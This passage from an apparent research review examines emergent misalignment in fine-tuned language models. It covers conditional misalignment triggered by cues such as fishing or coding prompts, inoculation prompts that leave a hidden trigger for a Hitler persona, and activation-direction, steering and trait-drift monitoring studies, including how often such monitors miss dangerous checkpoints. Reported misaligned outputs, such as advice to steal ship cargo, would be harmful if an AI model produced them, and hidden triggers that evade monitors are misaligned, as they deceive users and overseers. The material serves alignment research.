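Dubiński and colleagues examined several methods that seem to prevent emergent misalignment, including adding harmless data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. Evans gives the example of an answer that suggested stealing cargo from ships.

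The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The rates in the fish experiment are low, but insecure code had a much stronger effect. The researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for mixtures of up to 90% insecure code.

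These tests also make the educational control described earlier less reassuring. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for a security course were almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but the rate was 7.1% when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. With the same note, the rate for GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, was only 0.3%. The apparent intent behind the code still seems to matter, but at least in GPT-4.1, part of its effect was to change where misalignment appeared rather than to prevent it.

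Training on good data afterwards worked better. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. That was still about ten times its rate without that prompt.

A model may learn to misbehave under a different condition from the one a person would expect. In inoculation prompting, developers add a system prompt during training that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then remove it before use. Dubiński and colleagues used the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on data that would otherwise lead it to identify as Hitler. The resulting models almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour at a substantial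 rate. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for an invented word that marked the training context, as negating the prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs in both studies.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts which brought back a suppressed behaviour more strongly also put the model in an internal state closer to the one it had been in during training. The similarity of these states predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

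Conditional misalignment is better described as a general disposition that only certain prompts bring out, because those prompts can produce many kinds of misbehaviour. Learning only to poison fish recipes would not explain why a model suggests theft to someone interested in shipping. Under the definition used here, that suggestion is emergent misalignment, since a question about making money is outside the domain of recipes. Dubiński and colleagues likewise write that the conditional behaviour "is not itself narrow".

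This weakens one part of the argument about ease. Models can learn quite readily when to misbehave if their training data contain both harmful and harmless examples, but restricting what they do once the condition is met seems to be harder. As Dubiński and colleagues point out, the low rates of general misalignment that Kaczér and colleagues achieved may therefore reflect a condition too. Their medical model could still be broadly misaligned when an unrelated question contains medical cues, such as how to make a quick buck in a hospital. The usual questions contain no such cues, so we can't use them to tell a truly narrow model from a conditional one. Riché and Warncke (2026) warn more generally, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, that changes in the prompt between training and testing can be mistaken for changes in how a trait generalises.

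A condition on when misalignment appears is compatible with any number of dimensions, since a one-dimensional model could have higher severity on prompts that meet the condition. One result from the insecure-code mixtures doesn't fit that simple account. As the share of insecure code rose, so did the average rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt. But when the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell. They trained six models at each of three key mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. If the rate for each question were a single severity multiplied by a fixed sensitivity, it couldn't rise for most questions while falling for another. One internal cause could still produce this pattern if its effect on answers were nonlinear, so the result is stronger evidence against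 rank-one behaviour across questions than against a single direction inside the model.

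## Comparing the activation directions that different datasets produce

A more direct test for a shared internal cause is to extract a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models and measure the angles between the directions. The results so far conflict. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice usually give directions that point almost the same way, while models trained on code or some other kinds of data often don't.

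### How researchers extract a direction

The standard method is a difference of means, and Haseeb and Tahir describe it step by step. They started with 50 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The fine-tuned model read every answer, and at each layer they averaged its activations over the answer's tokens, so that long answers counted no more than short ones. They then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one for each question and took the mean of the 50 results:

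v = (1/50) Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

Here mᵢ and aᵢ are the averaged activations for the misaligned and aligned answers to question i. Dividing v by its length gives the direction.

Haseeb and Tahir warn that v may also encode differences in content or style, which could make two models' misalignment look more or less similar than it is. Suppose each model's v is the sum of a misalignment part of length 1 and a style part of length 2, at right angles to each other. If two models share the misalignment part but have perpendicular style parts, the cosine between their directions is only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If they share the style part but have perpendicular misalignment parts, the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8.

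The source of the answers also affects the comparison. Haseeb and Tahir gave all three of their models the same answers, which the medical model had written. This removes differences in how the models write, but some of the similarity between the resulting directions may come from the shared text. Other studies use each model's own answers, so their comparisons include differences in writing.

A second method uses the mean shift in activations that fine-tuning causes on a set of texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that such shifts contain information about the fine-tuning domain even when the texts are unrelated to it. The shifts therefore mix what a model has learned about, say, medicine with any change in its character.

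Even a reliable cosine similarity doesn't show that two vectors have the same effect on a model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines vectors that make a model carry out simple tasks, such as naming an object's colour. Cosine similarity poorly predicted whether a vector would still work with a differently worded prompt, and some pairs with cosines above 0.80 transferred less than 40% of the time.

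### Agreement among models trained on advice

Soligo and colleagues (2025) claim that the directions converge, though their paper is again described here second-hand. Li and colleagues report that the cosines between the paper's directions were mostly above 0.8. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026) summarise the result as convergence on nearly the same direction in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

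Other groups have found similar results for advice datasets. Weckauff and colleagues extracted a direction from each of their Qwen2.5-32B models by comparing harmful with harmless answers to 350 questions. The cosines between the medical, financial and sports directions ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. The legal and security directions had a cosine of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical direction. Nadaf used the second method on medical, financial and sports models. The similarity index of 0.90 mentioned earlier stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across 24 layers.

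Haseeb and Tahir also looked for shared components. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three advice models, which would almost never happen by chance, but the full rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.60. All three models also started from the same weights, so they may share heads for reasons that have little to do with misalignment.

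Models that share a direction for harmful answers can still differ in other respects. Weckauff and colleagues also extracted a direction for whether a model describes itself as misaligned, and it was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every model. The medical model identified with a description of a misaligned AI, while the legal and security models identified with a description of an aligned one, even though their harm directions were close. The self-description directions of the financial and insecure-code models had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Describing these models' misalignment therefore takes at least two directions, unless misalignment is defined to exclude self-description.

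Nearly all of this agreement comes from models trained on advice, so it shows that the subject of the advice matters fairly little, but not what would happen with a different kind of data. Only Weckauff and colleagues included insecure code, when they trained classifiers to recognise harmful answers from a model's activations. A classifier trained on any of the six models did better than chance on each of the other five. However, every model answered the same 350 questions. If certain questions draw harmful answers from all the models, a classifier could succeed partly by recognising those questions.

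### What changes when the data are code

Li and colleagues argue that the directions agree because the datasets have the same format. They start from the link, described earlier, between a question's distance from the training data and how badly the fine-tuned model answers it. They defined distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the question's last-token activation and the average activation of the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that activations from before the narrow fine-tuning predicted alignment scores afterwards, even when those activations came from the pre-trained model, before it had been trained as an assistant.

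The result depends somewhat on the distance measure. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign when Li and colleagues used straight-line distance, because that measure mostly tracked the length of the activation vectors. The judge's scores are also noisy. Their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60 on 200 answers.

By this measure of distance, the medical, financial and sports datasets lie close together and the code datasets lie much farther away. Li and colleagues therefore tested the effect of format directly by changing it while keeping the content the same. For example, they turned a question about blood donation into a request to complete a function that checks whether someone can donate. They also rewrote the insecure-code examples as requests for programming advice. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice or chat versions, with an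 average drop of 52.5%.

They then compared the directions:

| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
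| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The most informative rows are for the odd-tastes dataset, in which the assistant expresses harmless but unpopular preferences, such as liking recorders played out of tune. Training on it gave a direction close to the one from dangerous medical advice, with a cosine of 0.80. When Li and colleagues put the same preferences into code, the cosine fell to −0.12. In this case, the format affected the direction far more than whether the content was harmful did.

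Measurement error could explain part of the fall. The code versions cause less misalignment, so there may be fewer misaligned answers to average, and noise in an average pulls cosines towards zero. If two separate estimates of the same direction have a cosine of r, noise multiplies the cosine between one of them and a perfectly measured direction by about √r. Noise would reduce a true cosine of 0.8 to 0.2 only if r were about 0.06, meaning the estimate was almost entirely noise. Noise is therefore a better explanation for the 0.46 than for the values near or below zero.

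Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This increase is good evidence that the insecure-code direction is not a universal misalignment direction. But two unrelated mechanisms wouldn't obviously explain it either, because removing a perpendicular vector leaves the medical direction almost intact. The medical model's activations may have had a component along the insecure-code direction that suppressed harmful answers, or the removal may have disrupted something else about how the model answers. The experiment didn't test removing a random direction for comparison, and it covered only one pair of datasets in one model.

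Another of their experiments compared fine-tuning a model with prompting it to be evil. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.75 on 2,000 unfiltered questions. For the original models, it was −0.08 with an evil system prompt and +0.43 with eight examples of evil answers instead. The correlation with the evil system prompt varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma.

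Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. The comparison is evidence against a persona that is equally strong on every question, but it doesn't rule out one that is stronger on questions similar to the training data. Such a persona would fit the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

The standard difference-of-means direction can also fail to predict misalignment within a single model. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight usual questions, which barely changed their meaning but often changed how misaligned the answers were. The direction predicted these changes well for one model (a correlation of 0.69), weakly for another (0.34) and not at all for a third (−0.06). The correlation for distance was no better than −0.12 for any model. They then used regression to find the direction in the original model's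 activations that best predicted misalignment on their 822 other questions. This direction's correlations with the effects of the random tokens were 0.53 to 0.75. A single direction can therefore predict a fair amount about which prompts produce misaligned answers in one model, but the usual method doesn't always find it.

### Different directions from data in the same format

Bakman and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions from datasets in the same format, which suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. They extracted three difference-of-means directions from the models they had trained on acceptable answers, one each for misbehaviour about gender equality, privacy and physical safety. All the training data were ordinary questions and answers. Adding the directions to the original model produced more misaligned answers than adding random vectors did, so these directions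 do affect behaviour.

Bakman and colleagues take this as strong evidence that these datasets don't teach a single "evilness" vector. The result does show that a model can have several directions that each lead to bad answers. But their models were not emergently misaligned, since the misbehaviour stayed mostly in one area, so a claim about what emergently misaligned models share doesn't have to cover them. The answers compared also seem to have been about a different subject for each direction, whereas studies of emergent misalignment usually ask every model the same general questions. The gender direction may partly encode a preference for choosing people by sex, and the privacy direction a preference for keeping data, so we would expect low cosines between them.

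An unpublished draft from 2025 reports separate directions even among models trained on bad advice. Its author compared steering vectors from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Cosine within the cluster |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, from two separate groups | 0.85 |
| Risky financial advice and extreme sports | 0.75 |
| Profane but helpful answers, and malicious data | 0.41 |

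Cosines between the clusters were near zero or negative, such as −0.24 for medical advice and profanity. The first principal component of the six vectors accounted for 48.5% of their variance, which is weak evidence for a shared core because it is about what we would expect from three unrelated clusters. Three pairs of identical vectors, with each pair perpendicular to the others, would give a first component of 50% after their average was subtracted.

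The draft contradicts itself on whether the vectors share a core. Its introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60% to 80% of the similarity between the vectors, with domain-specific parts making up the rest. Its results section rejects a shared core and claims that the three mechanisms are independent. The draft supports independence with several tests, but most of them summarise the same cosines between six vectors in different ways, so they don't count as separate evidence.

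The split between medical advice and the other two kinds of advice also conflicts with the results from Li, Nadaf and Weckauff. This may be because the author took each vector from the layer where it worked best, which varied slightly between models. The same concept can have different directions in different layers, which would lower the cosines. The Llama model is also much smaller than most of the others. Until someone repeats the comparison at matched layers, the cluster of profane and malicious models is more interesting than the split within advice, because it involves a different type of bad behaviour.

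The draft also reports that steering vectors from the profane and malicious models were 57% to 64% effective on the advice models, but vectors from the advice models were only 12% to 15% effective on the profane and malicious ones. Its author suggests that profanity and malice produce a broader kind of misalignment.

A simpler explanation is that the advice models are easier to steer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that, in Gemma 3 12B, a vector's effect depended mainly on the setting where the researchers applied it and much less on its source. One vector transferred to other datasets without pointing in the same direction as their vectors. Successful transfer between the draft's clusters is therefore compatible with low cosine similarity, but it doesn't show which cluster is more fundamental.

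### Ten components in a vision-language model

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) estimates how many dimensions misalignment occupies within a single model, rather than comparing datasets. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which takes both images and text, on about 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, and the model became broadly misaligned. They found that the first ten principal components of its activations for misaligned responses accounted for 60% to 70% of the variance. They conclude that misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

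The measurement doesn't support that conclusion. Gulati and Raval decomposed the fine-tuned model's full activations, which also reflect the subject, wording and grammar of each response. They didn't decompose the change caused by fine-tuning, or the difference between misaligned and aligned responses. The original model's activations might be just as concentrated in ten components, in which case the result would be about language models in general. It therefore isn't good evidence for either view, although ten dimensions would count against a single direction if taken at face value.

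The models' behaviour in the same experiments is more useful evidence. With rank-8 adapters, the average misalignment score was 39 out of 100 on questions with images but only 1 on text-only questions. With rank-128 adapters, the scores were 71 and 41. The two sets contained different questions, so format was not the only difference, but the gap fits the idea that misalignment is strongest on inputs that resemble the training data.

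### Does format explain the disagreement?

Format explains the conflict between Soligo and colleagues and Li and colleagues better than the type of misalignment does. Datasets of harmless odd tastes and dangerous medical advice produced similar directions when both were in chat form, but rewriting the tastes as code removed the similarity. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar independence from subject matter. When they trained models on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, the same three of eight traits shifted most in all four cases. Askin and colleagues found that task had a stronger effect than subject, which also supports the explanation based on format, although a task is not quite the same as a format.

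But format doesn't explain why Bakman and colleagues found perpendicular directions in question-and-answer data. It also doesn't explain the draft's separation of profanity from bad medical advice, if that result holds up. The type of behaviour a model learns probably matters too, at least when the behaviours differ in more than subject.

It is also unclear whether format changes the misalignment itself or only the style that comes with it. In the toy example above, two models had the same misalignment part but a cosine of only 0.2 because their styles differed. Something similar could happen if models trained on code tend to answer ordinary questions with code. But if the misalignment parts are the same and the styles are perpendicular, the cosine can't be negative, so the −0.12 for odd tastes written as code would require the styles to be partly opposed or the misalignment parts to differ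 too.

Nadaf has some evidence that code and advice can share a misalignment direction. He used Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning and gave it the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Only the system prompt changed, so the differences in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences with a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code.

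The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to angles of about 45 degrees. Random subspaces overlapped by less than 0.001. A core shared by all four domains captured 89% of the code subspace and 94% of the sports subspace, so code was not an outlier. Most of this core lay outside a similar core for writing style. The original model therefore represents a reckless speaker in partly the same way for code and for advice. Fine-tuning on insecure code could use this shared structure, but Nadaf's comparison of fine-tuned models covered only the three advice datasets, so it doesn't show whether that happens.

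Two further comparisons would help to separate the explanations. The first is between two models trained on different content in code form, such as insecure code and medical advice rewritten as code. A high cosine between their directions would suggest that format determines the direction, but none of the six pairs that Li and colleagues report is of this kind. The second comparison would extract every model's direction from the same set of answers, with the original model as a baseline. If the cosines between code and advice models were no longer low, and were well above what the original model's activations on those answers could account for, the earlier difference was mostly one of style.

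## Tracking seven traits inside a model during fine-tuning

The studies in the previous section extracted a new direction from each fine-tuned model, so differences in style or in the sample answers could be mistaken for differences in misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues instead chose seven trait directions before any fine-tuning and measured how far each model moved along them during training, so all fine-tuned versions of a model share the same seven measures, whatever their training data.

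### How the measurement works

The traits are honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The method builds on earlier work on "persona vectors". According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers extract a persona vector by comparing a model's activations when they prompt it to show a trait with its activations when they prompt it to suppress that trait.

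For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues used five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions. This gave 150 activations of each kind at one middle layer. The trait's direction, d, is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1.

During fine-tuning, they regularly saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and ran it on 115 neutral prompts. Most were ordinary technical, ethical, emotional or casual questions, and 15 pressed the model to agree with the user. If h₀ is the average activation on these prompts before fine-tuning and hₖ is the average at checkpoint k, then the drift along a trait is

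d·(hₖ − h₀) / |h₀|

Dividing by the length of h₀ makes it possible to compare models whose activations differ in size. The seven results form the checkpoint's drift vector. Each result is an average over all the prompts, so the method can't detect a model that changes only under particular conditions.

Fixed directions are also useful only if they keep their meaning during fine-tuning. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues) reports that the arrangement of personality directions is very stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes. Most of the traits it studied are not among the seven tracked here, so the support is indirect.

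### The dominant axis

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. The datasets were bad medical advice, insecure code, answers that complied with harmful requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 48 drift vectors from the end of training.

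The first component accounted for 78.6% of the variance. Harmlessness (0.60) and helpfulness (0.52) have the largest weights, together making up 63% of the component's squared length. Honesty and corrigibility have smaller weights of the same sign, while power-seeking, confidence and sycophancy have the opposite sign. Fine-tuning usually moved models towards the power-seeking end.

This axis was stable. Leaving out any one dataset gave a new axis with a cosine of at least 0.989 to the original. Axes from adapters of rank 4 and rank 128 had cosines of 0.98 and 0.94 to the one from rank 16, even though the average rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% at rank 4 to 29% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved models in nearly the same direction as LoRA on the same data (a median cosine of 0.98). Adding vectors from the misaligned fully fine-tuned models to the original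 48 rotated the axis by only 8.5 degrees, but lowered the share of variance it explained to 69.3%.

Insecure code moved Llama a long way along this axis, while Li and colleagues found nearly perpendicular code and advice directions in Olmo. These findings can both be true because the seven traits cover only a small part of a change in thousands of dimensions. Two changes can have similar readings on all seven traits and still be nearly perpendicular overall if most of each change lies outside the space that the traits span.

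The analysis also used only final checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether the traits change together during training. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint, found that hallucination rose before malicious behaviour when the model was trained on medical data. Two behaviours that have both increased by the end of training may therefore have appeared at different times.

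### Could correlated traits create the axis?

The seven directions overlap, which could make unrelated changes look one-dimensional. For example, one of the prompts used to discourage power-seeking tells the model to be "fully corrigible", so the power-seeking and corrigibility directions partly measure the same thing. If two trait directions have a cosine of 0.6 and models drift in random directions, the two readings will have a correlation of 0.6. The first principal component then accounts for (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%, of their variance.

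Nghiem and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they replaced each drift with a random one of the same length and measured the size of the first component, repeating this 1,000 times. Next, they "whitened" the real readings by converting them to coordinates on seven perpendicular axes that span the same space. Finally, they analysed the full activations without using the traits.

| Model | First component, seven traits | 95th percentile with random drift | After whitening | Full activations |
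|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 50.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 66.5% | 90.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9% | 64.0% | 89.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 78.0% | 98.3% | 77.9% |
| All four together | 78.6% | 54.5% | 56.9% | Not comparable |

Whitening barely changed the result in Mistral, Qwen or Gemma, so overlap between the traits doesn't explain the axis in those models. Overlap matters more in Llama, where whitening lowered the first component's share by about 17 percentage points, and in the combined analysis, where the share fell by about 22. The combined share is also lower than the share in any single model, so the models' main axes must differ somewhat. The evidence therefore supports a dominant axis in each model better than it supports one axis common to all four.

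The comparison with random drift is probably too easy to pass. It gives each of a model's 12 runs its own random direction, but real runs on the same data with different seeds tend to move in similar directions, so the 12 runs are closer to four independent cases. Suppose the four datasets pushed a model in four perpendicular directions by equal amounts, with no differences between seeds. After subtracting the average, the first component would account for a third of the variance. If two of the datasets had almost no effect, it would account for about two-thirds.

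The shares for full activations in Mistral, Llama and Qwen are below two-thirds, so they aren't strong evidence that different datasets share a direction. Stronger evidence comes from datasets that Nghiem and colleagues didn't use to find the axis. After full fine-tuning on risky financial advice or subtle misinformation, every model's drift had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.96 with the power-seeking direction of the axis.

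### Ordinary fine-tuning moves models along the same axis

In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the models in nearly the same direction as harmful data did, with cosines of at least 0.90 to the axis. The mathematics data moved them only a small distance, so distance along the axis still helped separate harmless from harmful training. In Mistral and Qwen, harmless data moved the models a shorter distance and in a less similar direction.

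Longer training made distance along the axis much less useful as an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues trained all four models for 626 steps on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset. Misaligned answers stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on distance flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

Kaplan (2026) found a similar problem with the individual traits in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an independent study that ran Nghiem and colleagues' code on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training Qwen on correct medical advice changed its power-seeking reading, and replacing all the correct answers with harmful ones added about half that much further change. Yet the model trained on correct advice was no more likely to seek resources or influence in its answers. A change in a trait reading can therefore come mostly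 from fine-tuning itself, so isolating the effect of harmful content requires a comparison with matched harmless training.

Kaplan made this comparison for Qwen at several mixtures of correct and harmful advice. The table gives each trait's shift from the model trained on correct advice, as a percentage of its shift when all the advice was harmful.

| Share of harmful advice | Power-seeking | Honesty | Corrigibility | Confidence | Harmlessness |
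|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 54% |
| 50% | 49% | 42% | 37% | 35% | 81% |
| 75% | 71% | 66% | 56% | 58% | 101% |
| 90% | 94% | 93% | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| Difference between two seeds | 16% | 12% | 21% | 22% | 2% |

If the effect of harmful content were strictly one-dimensional, the columns would match apart from noise. The first four nearly match, given how much two training runs can differ. Harmlessness changed much earlier, by more than the measured difference between seeds can explain. However, that difference comes from only one pair of runs, and harmlessness had the smallest total shift.

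Some of the drift from ordinary training may also reflect a real loss of safety. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise found that 100 ordinary training examples could substantially disrupt refusals. The usual emergent misalignment questions are harmless, so they don't measure this drop in refusals.

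*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on tasks that weren't necessarily harmful made models riskier in many categories but safer on copyright, on average.

Alternatively, the axis may mainly measure movement away from the model's usual character as an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three larger models to play 275 roles and compared the resulting activations. The main difference between roles was how closely each resembled the default assistant, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the first component ran from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter.

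Helpfulness and harmlessness have the largest weights on Nghiem and colleagues' axis and are also central to the assistant's character. Both harmful and harmless training could weaken that character, which would explain why they move models the same way. Measuring the angle between the two axes in the same model would test this.

### Why seven readings predict misalignment better than one

Different combinations of trait changes can give the same position on the axis. Harmlessness has twice the weight of honesty, so a fall of 0.10 in harmlessness alone gives the same position as a fall of 0.20 in honesty alone. Something similar happened with the two Llama models described earlier. The model trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, and the one trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%.

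Nghiem and colleagues tested the value of this extra information by training a monitor for each model to predict its rate of misaligned answers. They used the four original datasets for training and three others for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to 72 questions were misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. These are the results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees:

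| Model | Dangerous checkpoints missed: single axis | Seven traits | False alarms: single axis | Seven traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

Most of the improvement came from Llama, the model in which the first component explained the least variance. In Gemma, where the first component explained nearly all of it, the other dimensions made no difference. The choice of traits mattered too. Monitors based on seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and those based on seven random directions missed 43.9%.

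The advantage nearly disappeared with ridge regression, a linear method. The regression missed 36 dangerous checkpoints using all seven traits and 42 using the single axis, with 53 false alarms in both cases. The extra information is therefore hard to use by adding a second weighted combination of traits.

The test datasets also weren't very different from the training ones, since bad medical advice resembles risky financial advice. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all the advice datasets from training, the monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from advice models. When they removed the extreme-sports dataset too, the figure rose to 68%, probably because three of the four models then had almost no dangerous examples to learn from.

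A matched control shows more directly that the monitors respond to harmful content. For each reckless answer in the extreme-sports dataset, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to the same prompt. Nghiem and colleagues trained each of the four models three times on each version. Training on the reckless version led to average misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with less than 0.5% for the safe version.

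In Llama, the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the seven-trait monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment for them. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Across all runs, the monitors missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised 2 false alarms among the other 216. Four of the misses were in Qwen, which had only 8 dangerous checkpoints.

These results still don't show that misalignment has seven dimensions, or even two. Nghiem and colleagues also removed traits one at a time, using only the training datasets to decide which to drop. A monitor using honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility did as well as one using all seven traits. A monitor using honesty alone missed 6 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, although that figure doesn't include false alarms. One using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 63, including every dangerous checkpoint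 in Llama.

One number may therefore be nearly enough to detect emergent misalignment in these models, but a model's position on the main drift axis is not the best number to use. The monitors predict only a single misalignment rate, so even a perfect monitor wouldn't distinguish a deceitful model from a reckless one with the same rate. Telling them apart requires behaviour profiles measured from the models' answers.

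## Causal tests: removing and adding directions

A model may move along a direction as it becomes misaligned without that movement causing the misbehaviour. To test for a causal role, researchers change the activations directly and see whether the behaviour changes too. If h is an activation and d is a direction of length 1, ablation replaces h with

h − (h·d)d

and steering replaces it with h + αd, where α sets the strength.

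If steering an aligned model with a direction makes it misaligned, the direction is sufficient for misalignment, at least at that strength. The direction is necessary for a misaligned model's misalignment if ablating it makes that model behave well. Finding both is compatible with misalignment having several directions, though people sometimes take it as proof that there is only one.

### Why passing both tests doesn't prove one dimension

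Suppose one direction makes a model deceitful and a second, perpendicular direction makes it hostile. Fine-tuning pushes the model 1 unit along each, and the judge counts an answer as misaligned only if the two amounts add up to more than 1.5.

| Model | Deceit | Hostility | Total | Counts as misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, deceit direction removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
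| Fine-tuned, hostility direction removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Original, 2 units of deceit added | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Original, 2 units of hostility added | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Each direction is both necessary and sufficient by the usual score, so someone who tested only the first direction would have no reason to look for the second.

A direction can also be necessary for misaligned behaviour without being specific to it. Ablation might stop harmful advice because the model can no longer play any character convincingly. Good experiments therefore include removing a random direction for comparison and testing which other abilities the model has lost. Steering experiments also need a coherence check, because steering too strongly turns every answer into nonsense, and the usual score doesn't count nonsense as misaligned.

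A more informative test varies the number of directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control of a behaviour. Adding and removing directions should both become more effective as the number of directions rises to that point, and the effect should then level off.

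In this test on two small models, one dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, although different extraction methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well. When a system prompt told the models to refuse all requests, including harmless ones, even five dimensions didn't give full control. The number of dimensions needed to control the same outward behaviour can therefore vary with the setting.

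### Removing a single direction

In the best-known ablation experiment on emergent misalignment, as Nadaf reports it, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from layer 24 of a model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 0.25%, while removing it only at layer 24 lowered the rate to 4%. Later layers can reintroduce a removed component, which may explain the difference. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

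These effects are large, but all the models started from the same released checkpoint. Nadaf writes that Soligo and colleagues also caution that one direction's success doesn't rule out a more complex, multi-dimensional representation.

Another of their findings suggests that fine-tuning does not add quite this direction to the model's activations. The direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the vector that a rank-one adapter adds, and removing it from the adapter's contribution lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The changes in activations that the two vectors produce became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. The direction may therefore be an intermediate step in a process that the adapter starts with a different vector.

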